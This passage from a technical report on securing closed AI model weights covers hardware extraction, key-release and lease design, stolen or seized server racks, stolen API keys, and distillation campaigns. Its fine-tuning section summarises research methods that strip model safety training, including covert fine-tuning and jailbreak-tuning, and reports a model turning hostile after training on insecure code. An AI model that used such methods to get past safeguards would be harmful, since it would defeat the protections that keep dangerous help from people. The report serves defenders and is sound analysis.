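To get the rest of the weights, she would have to repeat the operation on the other seven GPUs. If each attempt had a 90% chance of success, she would have a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight. If each had a 50% chance, her chance of succeeding on all eight would be about 0.4%. A failed attempt would probably destroy the chip, and she would then need another GPU holding the same part of the weights, for instance from a second server running the same model.

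All this changes if the opened GPU can obtain the other parts. It could do so in several ways.

- **By loading them in turn.** If the approved program assigns parts according to the order of the GPUs in the server, she can restart it eight times and put her opened GPU in a different position each time. The encrypted PCIe link to a B200 carried about 10 gigabytes per second in Asad and Grunseid's tests, so copying each part takes at least 12.5 seconds and all eight at least 100 seconds, not counting restarts. The key server would have to release the key each time.
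- **Through the key.** In the common two-layer arrangement, a single data key protects the entire file. If the GPU receives that key directly, a thief who reads it out of the GPU can decrypt all eight parts from a copy of the encrypted file.
- **From the other GPUs.** GPUs that share a model exchange data over NVLink. If a GPU may read any address in its neighbours' memory, an attacker who controls it could request their weights. Listening to its memory would not be enough, because she would need to make it send commands.

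The number of GPUs is therefore an obstacle only if the developer has deliberately prevented each one from obtaining more than its share of the weights. NVIDIA's descriptions of confidential mode don't suggest that it does this automatically. Usually, the confidential virtual machine holds the key and distributes the weights, so software decides which weights each GPU receives.

### Making extraction harder

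#### Encrypting the HBM

If the processor encrypted everything it wrote to HBM, a probe on the wires would record only ciphertext. The thief would then have to reach the caches, registers or keys inside the processor chip, where the features are thousands of times smaller than the connections between the chips.

Encrypting a GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would slow the GPU or take up chip area. A B200 moves about 8 terabytes per second to and from its memory. Asad and Grunseid measured a limit of 13.9 gigabytes per second for encryption on one CPU core, so keeping up would take almost 600 such cores. The encryption would have to be built into the GPU's memory controllers. NVIDIA knows how to do this, since it has done so for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is slower. Chrapek and colleagues expected HBM encryption to slow the GPU noticeably.

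Designers would also have to choose the right kind of encryption. The kind that TEE.fail exploited in server processors would hide the weights fairly well, because they do not change while the model runs. But intermediate results do change, and HyperTheft shows that patterns in changing ciphertext can reveal weights. Varying the ciphertext with every write would prevent this leak, but the GPU would need a counter for each block of memory. Some research proposals for faster confidential GPUs keep these counters in HBM because they assume nobody can tap it. A successful attack on HBM would undermine those designs too.

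#### Tamper sensors

The hardware security modules that banks use for their keys often have a mesh of fine conductors around the circuitry, and the module erases its keys if someone drills or cuts through the mesh. Other sensors react to unusual temperatures, voltages or light.

An accelerator could do the same by wiping its session keys and cutting power to its memory when it detects an intrusion. Nertney and Mandakolathur list no intrusion sensors among the protections in Hopper or Blackwell. Engineers would have to design the sensors around the cooling system, because a sealed enclosure traps heat and a GPU produces far more of it than a bank's module. The sensors would also need to keep working while the server was off, or a thief could disable them before restarting it.

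A false alarm does little harm if it erases only session keys and weights, because the operator can restart the server and reload the model within minutes. If it also erases the GPU's permanent identity key, each false alarm costs the operator an expensive GPU, but a thief cannot return the device to service after a failed attempt. A sensible design might erase only the session keys and weights when signals are ambiguous, and erase the identity key too when there are clear signs of drilling.

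Sensors work best against a thief who has to cut into the hardware. They would not detect an electromagnetic probe held outside the package. Shielding would weaken the chip's electromagnetic emissions, and adding random noise or changing the order of the arithmetic would make them harder to read, though changing the order also slows the model.

#### Assigning parts to particular GPUs

The developer can encrypt each of the eight parts under its own key and have the key server release each key to only one registered GPU. A thief who opened one of these GPUs would then get only 125 gigabytes, however often she restarted the server. This requires no new physical protection, and attestation reports can already identify individual GPUs.

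Splitting the weights across eight GPUs protects them only if the keys go directly to the GPUs. If the keys go to the confidential virtual machine, as in NVIDIA's current mode, that machine can still decrypt all eight parts, and a thief could attack the CPU's memory instead. The approved program must also stop each GPU from reading its neighbours' weights over NVLink and let it read only the results it needs.

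The main burden falls on the operator. When a GPU fails, a spare cannot take over its part until the developer registers the spare, and the operator can no longer move models freely between servers. In a fleet of thousands of GPUs, where failures are routine, registration would have to be fast. It could be automatic for ordinary failures, but then a thief who had opened one GPU could pretend that another had failed and request its part for the opened one. The key server should therefore keep a permanent record of which part each GPU has received and never give any GPU a second part.

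## Stolen, seized or diverted accelerators that were approved to run the model

Registering GPUs limits which machines can receive the weights, but it doesn't stop someone from taking those machines. A provisioned accelerator is one the developer has already approved to receive the key. A weight thief who steals one doesn't need to forge anything, because the machine is genuine and passes the key server's checks. These accelerators used to stay in the data centres of developers and large cloud companies, but developers now also put them in customers' buildings, where a burglar, the customer or the local government can take them.

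### Closed models in customers' buildings

In 2025, Google Cloud announced that Gemini, Google's closed model, would run on NVIDIA Blackwell servers on customers' premises, either connected to outside networks or cut off from them ("air-gapped"). According to NVIDIA, by May 2026 Gemini 3.0 was in preview on Dell servers, and SpaceXAI planned to bring its own models to Dell's hardware. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that Cirrascale, a US cloud company, offers Gemini on a single eight-GPU Dell server owned by either Cirrascale or the customer. Cohere's *Security Model* covers a related product, Model Vault Encrypted, but describes it on machines at a cloud provider, not on a server handed over to a customer.

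NVIDIA says the biggest risk for model providers is that the infrastructure owner will steal the weights. Under the blueprint in its *Reference Implementations*, the provider delivers the weights encrypted and sets the rules for releasing the key, while the customer runs the machines and decides how to keep them available.

Whoever ends up with the rack always has the encrypted files and the chips' identity keys, since both survive a power cut. What else they have depends on how they got the rack.

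| Event | Keys and readable weights in memory | Key server, if it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen while switched off | Gone | Releases the key if the thief can reach it before the developer withdraws approval |
| Seized while running | Still there while the power stays on | Not needed until the next restart |
| Moved, with its network connection intact | Gone during the move, reloaded afterwards | Releases the key as usual unless it checks the location |
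| Kept by a government, with staff and credentials | Still there, and reloadable | Releases the key as usual until the developer withdraws approval |

If a stolen, seized or diverted rack holds a cached key or an offline licence, whoever has the rack can restart the model without contacting the key server.

### Stolen while switched off

A thief who takes a rack that has been off long enough for its GPU memory to fade gets no readable weights. When the power goes off, the CPU loses the keys that encrypt the virtual machine's memory. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says the processor generates these keys internally and destroys them when the protected environment shuts down, so a dump of the memory modules contains only ciphertext. The GPU loses its session keys and, more gradually, the weights in its memory.

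The thief does have the disks. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide*, written for organisations that train a model together, gives an idea of what they may hold. The package it describes contains an encrypted file system, the firmware, a launch script, a small start-up program that attests, and a log that anyone can read. The thief might learn something about the customer from the log, but she cannot use the encrypted files without a key.

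A stolen rack still passes attestation when a thief plugs it in somewhere else, because its hardware and software are the ones the developer approved. If the key server accepts requests from any network and nobody has reported the theft, it releases the key and the model starts. The thief can then use the model or attack the running machine in her own laboratory. Once the developer withdraws approval, the same request fails, and the GPUs are useful only for other work.

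The risk from theft depends heavily on where the key server is. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider loads its keys into a key server on the customer's premises. This suits a customer who wants the model to keep running when the internet fails, but a thief who takes the key server along with the rack may have everything needed to start the model. Once the key server is disconnected, the developer can't use it to withdraw approval. A well-configured key server stays locked after a power cut until staff unlock it with their own credentials, which would stop a thief unless they could also get the staff to unlock it.

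This risk does not apply to hardware that has not yet been provisioned. Dell Technologies says its technicians install the Gemini servers in the customer's data centre, and Google then deploys the software. If the developer registers the GPUs only after installation, a server stolen in transit cannot be used to obtain the weights.

### Starting without the key server

If a customer doesn't want or can't have a connection to the developer, a vendor can store the key to the weights on the server with a technique called sealing. The chip derives an encryption key from its own secret and the fingerprint of the running program, then uses it to encrypt the weights' key. Only the same chip running the same program can decrypt it. Fortanix offers this for air-gapped sites and says in *agentic ai with verifiable trust security sovereignty for ai factories and enterprises* that it makes cloned disks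 and firmware rollbacks fail.

Sealing the decryption key to a server's chip protects the weights from someone who copies the disk, because their own machine has a different chip. It doesn't protect them from someone who takes the whole server, which still has the right chip and program and so can unseal the key at every start, wherever it is. The developer can cancel the contract, remove the machine from its approved list and ask NVIDIA to revoke the GPU's certificate, but the server will still start because it never checks for these changes. NVIDIA advises operators of air-gapped sites to store the reference values for attestation in advance, so the stored copies don't reflect later withdrawals.

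An expiry date would give limited protection because the thief controls the machine's clock. A processor can count the time since it was switched on, but after a shutdown the program has to get the date from somewhere else. A limit on the number of starts is harder to get around if a security chip keeps the count, but the thief needs only one start and can then leave the machine running for as long as the hardware lasts.

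An online check avoids the problem with the date. Every start needs a fresh attestation, so the thief cannot get the key unless the server, which has the current list, releases it.

Cirrascale's description of its air-gapped Gemini server doesn't make clear whether a stolen server could still decrypt the model. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the model exists only in volatile memory and that "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone." He also said that customers who never connect to an outside network get new versions by swapping the server for one that arrives with the new model. If the server is delivered with the power off, the model can't be in volatile memory. Either the encrypted weights travel on its disks and the key reaches the site some other way, or the server already has a means of decrypting them. Google's connected version does have local drives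 for its confidential virtual machines, six of 15.36 terabytes each, according to Google Cloud's *how it works*. A buyer would learn more about the protection by asking how the air-gapped server restarts after a power cut than by reading the announcement.

### Seized while running

Someone who takes over a building while the rack is still running has the model loaded and ready to use. The easiest course is to leave everything where it is, which a police force or an army occupying the building could do. Moving the rack while it runs would be awkward, since Google's machine has six 2,800-watt power supplies, and a network change might interrupt the service.

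Withdrawing approval has no immediate effect on a running server. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* gives decryption failure "during boot or startup" as the expected result after the provider disables a key. A server that started before then already has its key and could keep running for months.

Other software usually handles this with a lease, a permission that expires unless the program renews it. The approved program would contact the key server every hour, for example, and erase the weights if it got no valid answer. This works well against someone who wants to use the model, because the lease expires whether they block the network or the developer refuses to renew it.

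A lease that erases the weights when it expires works less well against someone who wants to extract the weights than against someone who only wants to run the model. The erasing code runs inside the virtual machine, and the host decides when that machine gets processor time. Cohere lists this control over scheduling among its remaining risks, though only as a threat to availability. An attacker who has taken over the host could freeze the virtual machine before the lease expires. The program could then neither answer questions nor erase the weights, which would stay in the GPU's memory while the attacker prepared to extract them. A timer in the GPU's firmware would prevent this.

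Cirrascale claims a stronger defence. Driggers said that any violation of the confidential computing rules turns the machine off and leaves a marker, and that the machine must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. He did not say which actions trigger the shutdown, and no outside test has confirmed the claim. Attempts to change settings or attach debugging tools probably would trigger it. It is doubtful that a probe on a memory module would, because NVIDIA says its confidential mode does not protect against physical attacks.

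A running server on hostile premises is an ideal target for the published memory attacks. NVIDIA's blueprint supports fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors, both of which TEE.fail affects. It also supports AMD's EPYC 7003, from one of the generations that Buhren and Krachenfels broke. A developer can reasonably argue that nobody will get the chance to carry out these attacks in a guarded data centre, but on a customer's premises that argument depends entirely on the customer.

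### Moved, with the connection intact

A dishonest customer could also move the rack to another country and route its traffic through the original site. The machine, software and network address would appear unchanged to the key server. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that even a provider's endorsement would not reveal the move immediately.

Network delay offers an independent check. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and no relay can beat it. If a server sends a random number to the machine and gets a signed answer after a round trip of t seconds, of which the machine needed at least p seconds to compute the answer, then the machine is at most

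d = 200,000 × (t − p) / 2 kilometres

away. That is 100 kilometres for every millisecond. The attacker can delay an answer but cannot hurry it, so she can make the rack look farther away than it is and never nearer.

Cables take detours and routers add delays that vary from minute to minute, so the developer has to accept some extra delay. If the developer accepts 1 extra millisecond, the rack could have moved 100 kilometres undetected, and with 10 milliseconds it could have moved 1,000. Singapore and Hong Kong are about 2,600 kilometres apart, so secretly moving a rack from one to the other and relaying its traffic back would add at least 26 milliseconds. A nearby checking server would easily detect that delay, but one on another continent might not, because the normal variation on such a long route can hide it.

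By Sakurai's figures, the time a TPM takes to sign a quote can vary by 250 milliseconds, which is enough to ruin the measurement because it corresponds to 25,000 kilometres, more than the distance between any two points on Earth. To avoid this, the machine would have to attest once, agree on a session key and then answer each timing challenge with that key, which takes microseconds. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach list timing bounds among the defences in their own design and say the bounds make long relay paths observable, but they give no measured accuracy. Until somebody publishes tests on real networks, a developer should treat such a check as able to catch moves between countries but not across town.

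The timing check locates whatever holds the session key, which is the approved server itself as long as its protected environment is intact. But an attacker who has extracted the server's attestation key can still defeat the check by relaying through a cheap computer left at the original site. That computer can sign quotes, agree on the session key and answer every challenge on time. The key server would then release the weights' key to it, and the attacker could open the encrypted file anywhere. Against this attacker, the location check adds little protection beyond the chip's resistance to physical attack.

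### What smugglers have taken so far

Smugglers can divert large numbers of AI servers. In October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the indictment accuses him of giving manufacturers false papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then having freight companies send the servers on to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100 GPUs, at about $7.6 million. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

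A larger case involves the server maker Super Micro. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, drawing on Bloomberg, describes an alleged scheme to send about $2.5 billion worth of servers to buyers in China under the name of a company in Bangkok. The participants allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to dummy servers to fool compliance officers. Prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder in March 2026, and he pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. In September, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of B300 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Bloomberg's sources said US officials believe China has already obtained at least 115,000 restricted NVIDIA processors this way.

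Most of these cases are accusations that no court has tested. They also involve a different kind of theft, in which smugglers bought ordinary new servers to sell their computing power. None of the accounts mentions a closed model's weights. Servers that hold an encrypted Gemini or Grok on a customer's premises are rarer than blank H100 servers, and there is no public record of anyone stealing one. These products are so new that the lack of known thefts is weak evidence about the risk.

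The cases still show developers which checks fail. Invoices, shipping papers and an inspector's list of serial numbers all failed, or allegedly did. A GPU's identity key is harder to transfer to another machine than a serial-number sticker, and a dummy server cannot sign a challenge without one. Regular attestation would have exposed the dummies in Bangkok. The real servers in China could have answered for them through a relay, but that would have added tens of milliseconds of delay.

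### Kept by a host government

A government can take control of a rack without moving it. It can order the customer's staff to keep working, forbid them to tell the developer, and use their passwords. The rack's heartbeats still arrive on time, and it passes a location check because it is still in its approved location.

How much the government gains depends on whose credentials it has. The customer's administrators can start and stop the machines and send requests, so with their cooperation the government can use the model on those machines. Whoever can change the rules for releasing the weights' key controls the key. If the developer or its partner employs such a person in the country, the government may be able to get a plaintext copy of the weights with one order. A developer that wants to prevent this will keep the key server, and everyone who can edit its policy, outside the country.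 NVIDIA's templates leave room for this because they allow a key server inside or outside the customer's cluster (*Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*).

Even without those credentials, the government has months of undisturbed access to approved, running hardware, so the physical attacks on CPU memory are far more realistic than they are for a technician with a few minutes at a rack. A lease doesn't help while the developer suspects nothing, because the key server keeps renewing it.

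### Finding out, and withdrawing approval

The developer may learn of a burglary when the customer calls, or when the machine stops sending signals. In NVIDIA's example deployment, operators monitor regular attestation signals, failed certificate requests and every use of the key server. A broken cable also stops the signals, so a site with a poor connection will produce many false alarms. A request from an unexpected network or an unscheduled restart is stronger evidence. None of these signs would appear in the case of the compliant government.

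A developer that runs its own key server can withdraw approval in minutes by removing the machine from the server's list, and the machine's next request for the key fails. NVIDIA's runbook includes an emergency procedure for disabling key release altogether. That should be a last resort, because if all customers' copies depend on one key, disabling it also stops every honest customer's server from restarting. Giving each site its own master key avoids this.

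Asking NVIDIA to revoke the GPU's certificate can take longer to work, because a verifier may be using a stored copy of NVIDIA's data. NVIDIA requires its commercial customers to publish how often they refresh that copy and to warn users that NVIDIA's data may change more often.

The list should name the machines the developer accepts, not those it has banned. Under Intel's endorsement scheme, a thief could give a banned processor a new identity by resetting it, but that identity would not be on a list of accepted machines.

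Withdrawal comes too late if the attacker has already extracted the weights' key.

### A rack that is worthless to steal

A developer can set up protections so that someone who steals a rack gets only encrypted files and used GPUs, but each protection makes the model less available to honest customers.

| Rule | What it takes from the thief | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| No key stored at the site, sealed or otherwise | Starting the model offline | No restart while the connection is down |
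| Key server in the developer's hands, in another country, with a list of accepted machines | A key server she can seize with the rack | Every restart depends on the developer |
| A person confirms the first start after any unplanned shutdown | The hours before anyone reports the theft | Every power cut ends with a phone call |
| A short lease for running servers | Use of the model after withdrawal | A long network failure stops the service |
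| A timing check from a nearby server | A quiet move to another country | Another server to maintain near each site, and false alarms when networks change |

The first three rules are enough to protect the weights if a burglar steals a rack that is switched off. This holds even if the burglar extracts the machine's attestation key, because the key server will not release the decryption key until a person has checked with the site. If someone seizes a running rack, they can no longer use the model once the lease expires, but the weights are safe only if nobody can extract them from the chips, which no key server rules can guarantee.

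Changing the length of the lease helps one side at the other's expense. The table assumes a server that produces 10,000 tokens a second and a thief who takes over just after a renewal.

| Lease | Longest network failure the customer can sit out | Tokens the thief can still generate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 36 million |
| 24 hours | 1 day | 864 million |
| 30 days | 1 month | 26 billion |

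A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If those hours are spread over fifty short interruptions, a customer with a one-hour lease may never notice, provided the program renews well before the lease runs out. If they come all at once, the model is unavailable for about eight hours. The customer can reduce this risk by adding a second network link, and the developer can reduce it by adding a second key server, though NVIDIA's standard release does not cover redundant key servers and NVIDIA leaves them to the operator.

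Some of the customers who most want a model on their own premises, such as banks and government agencies, want it there because they can't accept any connection to the developer. An employee of the developer could bring them the key on a tamper-resistant token each time the model starts, and take the token away afterward. A burglar would then find no key at the site, but after a power cut at night the model would stay down until the employee arrived.

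## Using or imitating the model through authorised access

Hardware-locked encryption restricts which machines can read a model's weights, but it doesn't restrict who can send the model questions. When a customer logs in and sends a question, an approved program that already holds the decrypted weights computes the answer, so the customer doesn't need the key. An attacker with the same login gets the same service. The encryption therefore doesn't prevent the attacker from using the model through that login or training a substitute model on its answers.

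Someone who wants to use or imitate the model only has to get past ordinary account security, such as passwords, payment checks and monitoring. Programs usually log in with an API key, a string of text that takes the place of a password. An API key is much easier to steal than the attestation key inside a chip, because programmers paste API keys into code and configuration files and sometimes publish them by mistake.

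### Stolen logins and resold access

In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that strangers were using its customers' API keys for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft sued that December. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), it named four members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, they collected keys that customers had exposed publicly and altered what the service would produce. They then sold access along with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

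Microsoft says the group got in using Microsoft customers' access keys. Those keys would still have worked if the models had run under hardware-locked encryption.

When someone uses a stolen key, the legitimate customer usually gets the bill. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described similar thefts of cloud logins, which it called "LLMjacking", and estimated that a victim could be billed more than $46,000 a day. A customer will eventually notice charges that large, so stolen keys are poorly suited to a long campaign.

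Resellers who want steady access open accounts under false names instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell Claude to AI laboratories in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it commercially. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, the network replaced it with another.

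### What the owner keeps

Because the model stays on machines that the owner or its partners run, the owner can still log requests, ban accounts and shut the model down. The logs also help identify the attacker. Anthropic used network addresses and data attached to the requests to trace some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic also banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

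A developer loses much of this control if an attacker takes over a deployment partner, a company that runs the model for its own customers or resells it to them. Suppose a cloud company serves the model to 10,000 businesses, and an intruder gains control of the system that issues their accounts. The developer may see only the partner's combined traffic. The partner holds the logs that could identify the intruder, who may be able to change them. The developer can cut off the partner, but then all 10,000 businesses lose the service. If the model runs on the partner's own servers, the cutoff may not take effect until the servers restart or their lease expires.

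Even an honest partner can make abuse harder to trace. In September 2026, US agencies described Chinese companies sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that remove identifying data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Confidential computing can make monitoring even harder, because only software inside the protected environment can screen requests that customers have encrypted.

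But the weights remain encrypted throughout. Once the partner has removed the intruder and replaced its customers' logins, it can resume the service with the same model.

### Removing safeguards through fine-tuning

Several developers let paying customers fine-tune a model. The customer uploads examples of the behaviour she wants, and the developer trains the model further on them. She then gets a private version that runs on the developer's servers. She has changed the weights without seeing them, and the hardware lock doesn't prevent this because the developer has approved the training program.

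Small amounts of harmful training data undid the safety training of earlier models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of harmful answers to their 330 test requests rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on 340 examples at an estimated cost of about $245 and reported a 95% success rate.

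OpenAI automatically screens uploaded training examples for harmful content. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* by using examples that each looked harmless. The GPT-4 model they fine-tuned followed harmful instructions 99% of the time, and neither inspection of the data nor safety tests of the finished model detected the attack.

The training data doesn't have to be about harmful topics. Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model then gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to programming.

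Providers' defences had improved by 2025, but researchers could still defeat them. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern moderation blocked some earlier attacks, and that other earlier attacks removed only part of the safeguards or made the model less capable. The paper's own method worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which then gave detailed help with weapons and cyberattacks. All of these experiments used models that are now at least a year old, so they do not show how well current fine-tuning services resist such attacks.

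A provider can also offer fine-tuning only to customers whose identity it has checked, or screen the tuned version's answers as well as its training data. Because the tuned version stays on the provider's servers, the provider can also delete it.

CBS News describes "abliteration", a way of modifying a model so that it stops refusing requests. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under that search term. Nobody can modify a model this way without having its weights.

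### How distillation works

An attacker who wants her own model can use distillation. Companies also distil their own models into smaller versions that cost less to run. The larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student.

At each step, the teacher assigns a probability to every token it might produce next. If the student's trainers can see all these probabilities, they adjust the student's weights to reduce

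L = −Σ p_T(v) · log p_S(v)

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and p_S(v) the student's. The student learns which tokens the teacher considered and how likely it found each one, as well as which one it chose.

An outsider usually gets only the text. She therefore has to train with

L = −log p_S(y)

where y is the token the teacher actually produced. This gives her much less information per answer, so she needs more answers.

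The teacher's reasoning is often the most valuable text. Many recent models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and a student learns more from those steps than from the answer alone. OpenAI and Anthropic treat much of this reasoning as protected, so distillers try to recover it indirectly. Anthropic found DeepSeek prompting Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind answers it had already given.

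Distillers can also use the teacher to grade answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude do this using set criteria. The grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from its scores. With this method, the student doesn't copy the teacher's wording and can come up with solutions that the teacher didn't produce.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

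OpenAI made the first of the year's accusations in February, in a memo to the House select committee on China. The memo described accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching OpenAI's models through third-party routers that disguised where the requests came from, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters. Later that month, Anthropic published accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, with separate figures for each. In June, according to Euronext, Anthropic wrote to two senators about a campaign larger than those three combined, by operators it linked to Alibaba.

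| Accuser | Accused | Exchanges | Accounts | What the campaign sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, part of the same 24,000 | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of the same 24,000 | Coding and tool use |
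| Anthropic, June | Operators linked to Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Not broken down |
| OpenAI, September | A core group linked to Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 15,000 users in the whole campaign | Hidden reasoning |

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. DeepSeek's total is less than a hundredth of the other two laboratories' combined, but a few hundred thousand well-chosen reasoning examples can be more useful than millions of routine ones.

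Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Unlike weight thieves, distillers depend on continued access because they have to come back for each new model.

OpenAI disclosed its own case on 30 September, which Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, describes as an accusation of wide-scale distillation. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that the campaign began in July and that OpenAI says it disrupted the activity. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to train their latest models. According to International Business Times UK,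 this claim came from anonymous sources and none of the three companies had confirmed it.

The accusers compete with the accused and have not published the logs behind their claims. Anthropic's attributions are still fairly specific. It matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with its published product plans, and in some cases had confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. This is good evidence that the laboratories collected answers, but weaker evidence of how much those answers improved their models.

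### The US agencies' advisory and the replies

In April 2026, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

A more technical document followed on 8 September (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026), when NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, announced a joint advisory with the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and dates the campaigns to at least late 2024.

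CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the agencies' claim that DeepSeek drew on four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT and one of Grok. Moonshot allegedly used 18 US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The Next Web adds that Z.AI allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. When providers blocked one route, the companies' systems switched to another automatically.

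The agencies also say the widely quoted $5.6 million training cost of DeepSeek's best-known model leaves out the data DeepSeek got through distillation. The fees for that data were probably modest, but the figure also leaves out the larger sum American companies had spent developing the teacher models.

The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". They acknowledged that distillation can be legitimate.

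None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Moonshot had earlier denied building its models through distillation. Alibaba did not immediately reply to Anthropic's accusation in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

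The legal position is unsettled. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in November 2026, notes that distillation is not illegal. It also reports that Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department in July that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in Fortune that US export controls restrict chips and do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic can still enforce their terms of service by banning accounts, but that has little effect on a laboratory using false names.

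### How good a substitute gets

Distillation can transfer particular skills with little data and computation. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues started from an open model with 32 billion weights and trained it on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. When they let the model think for longer, it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Most of its ability came from the open model's original training, and the 1,000 examples taught it to use that ability better.

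DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model shows what a student can do with unrestricted access to the teacher's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training smaller models on 800,000 examples, mostly from R1. A student with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, against 71.5%. It is cheap to run and close to the teacher on these tests, but they cover skills it was trained on.

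Imitation transfers skills much less well when the training examples do not cover them. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters at first rated the models about as good as ChatGPT because the models had picked up its confident, well-organised style. More targeted tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training data did not cover well. These models had at most 13 billion weights, and a laboratory that starts with its own strong model has much less to copy.

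Moonshot is such a laboratory. According to CBS News, Moonshot says that Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but does better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. These benchmark results are Moonshot's own. If the US agencies are right that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers, K3 surpassed one of its teacher models at that task. Simple imitation is unlikely to explain this, so Moonshot's own training methods, or answers from several teacher models, probably contributed.

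Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and official notices. Its findings, carried by The Straits Times, were that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, but helps developers put selected skills into smaller, cheaper models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that Anthropic's figures don't measure how widespread the practice is in China. The published numbers therefore don't fully support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy.

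A substitute may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep protections against uses such as developing bioweapons or carrying out cyberattacks, because a distiller collects the answers it wants and has no reason to copy the refusals. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic offered no measurements, and a distiller can add its own safety training.

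### Making the answers less useful

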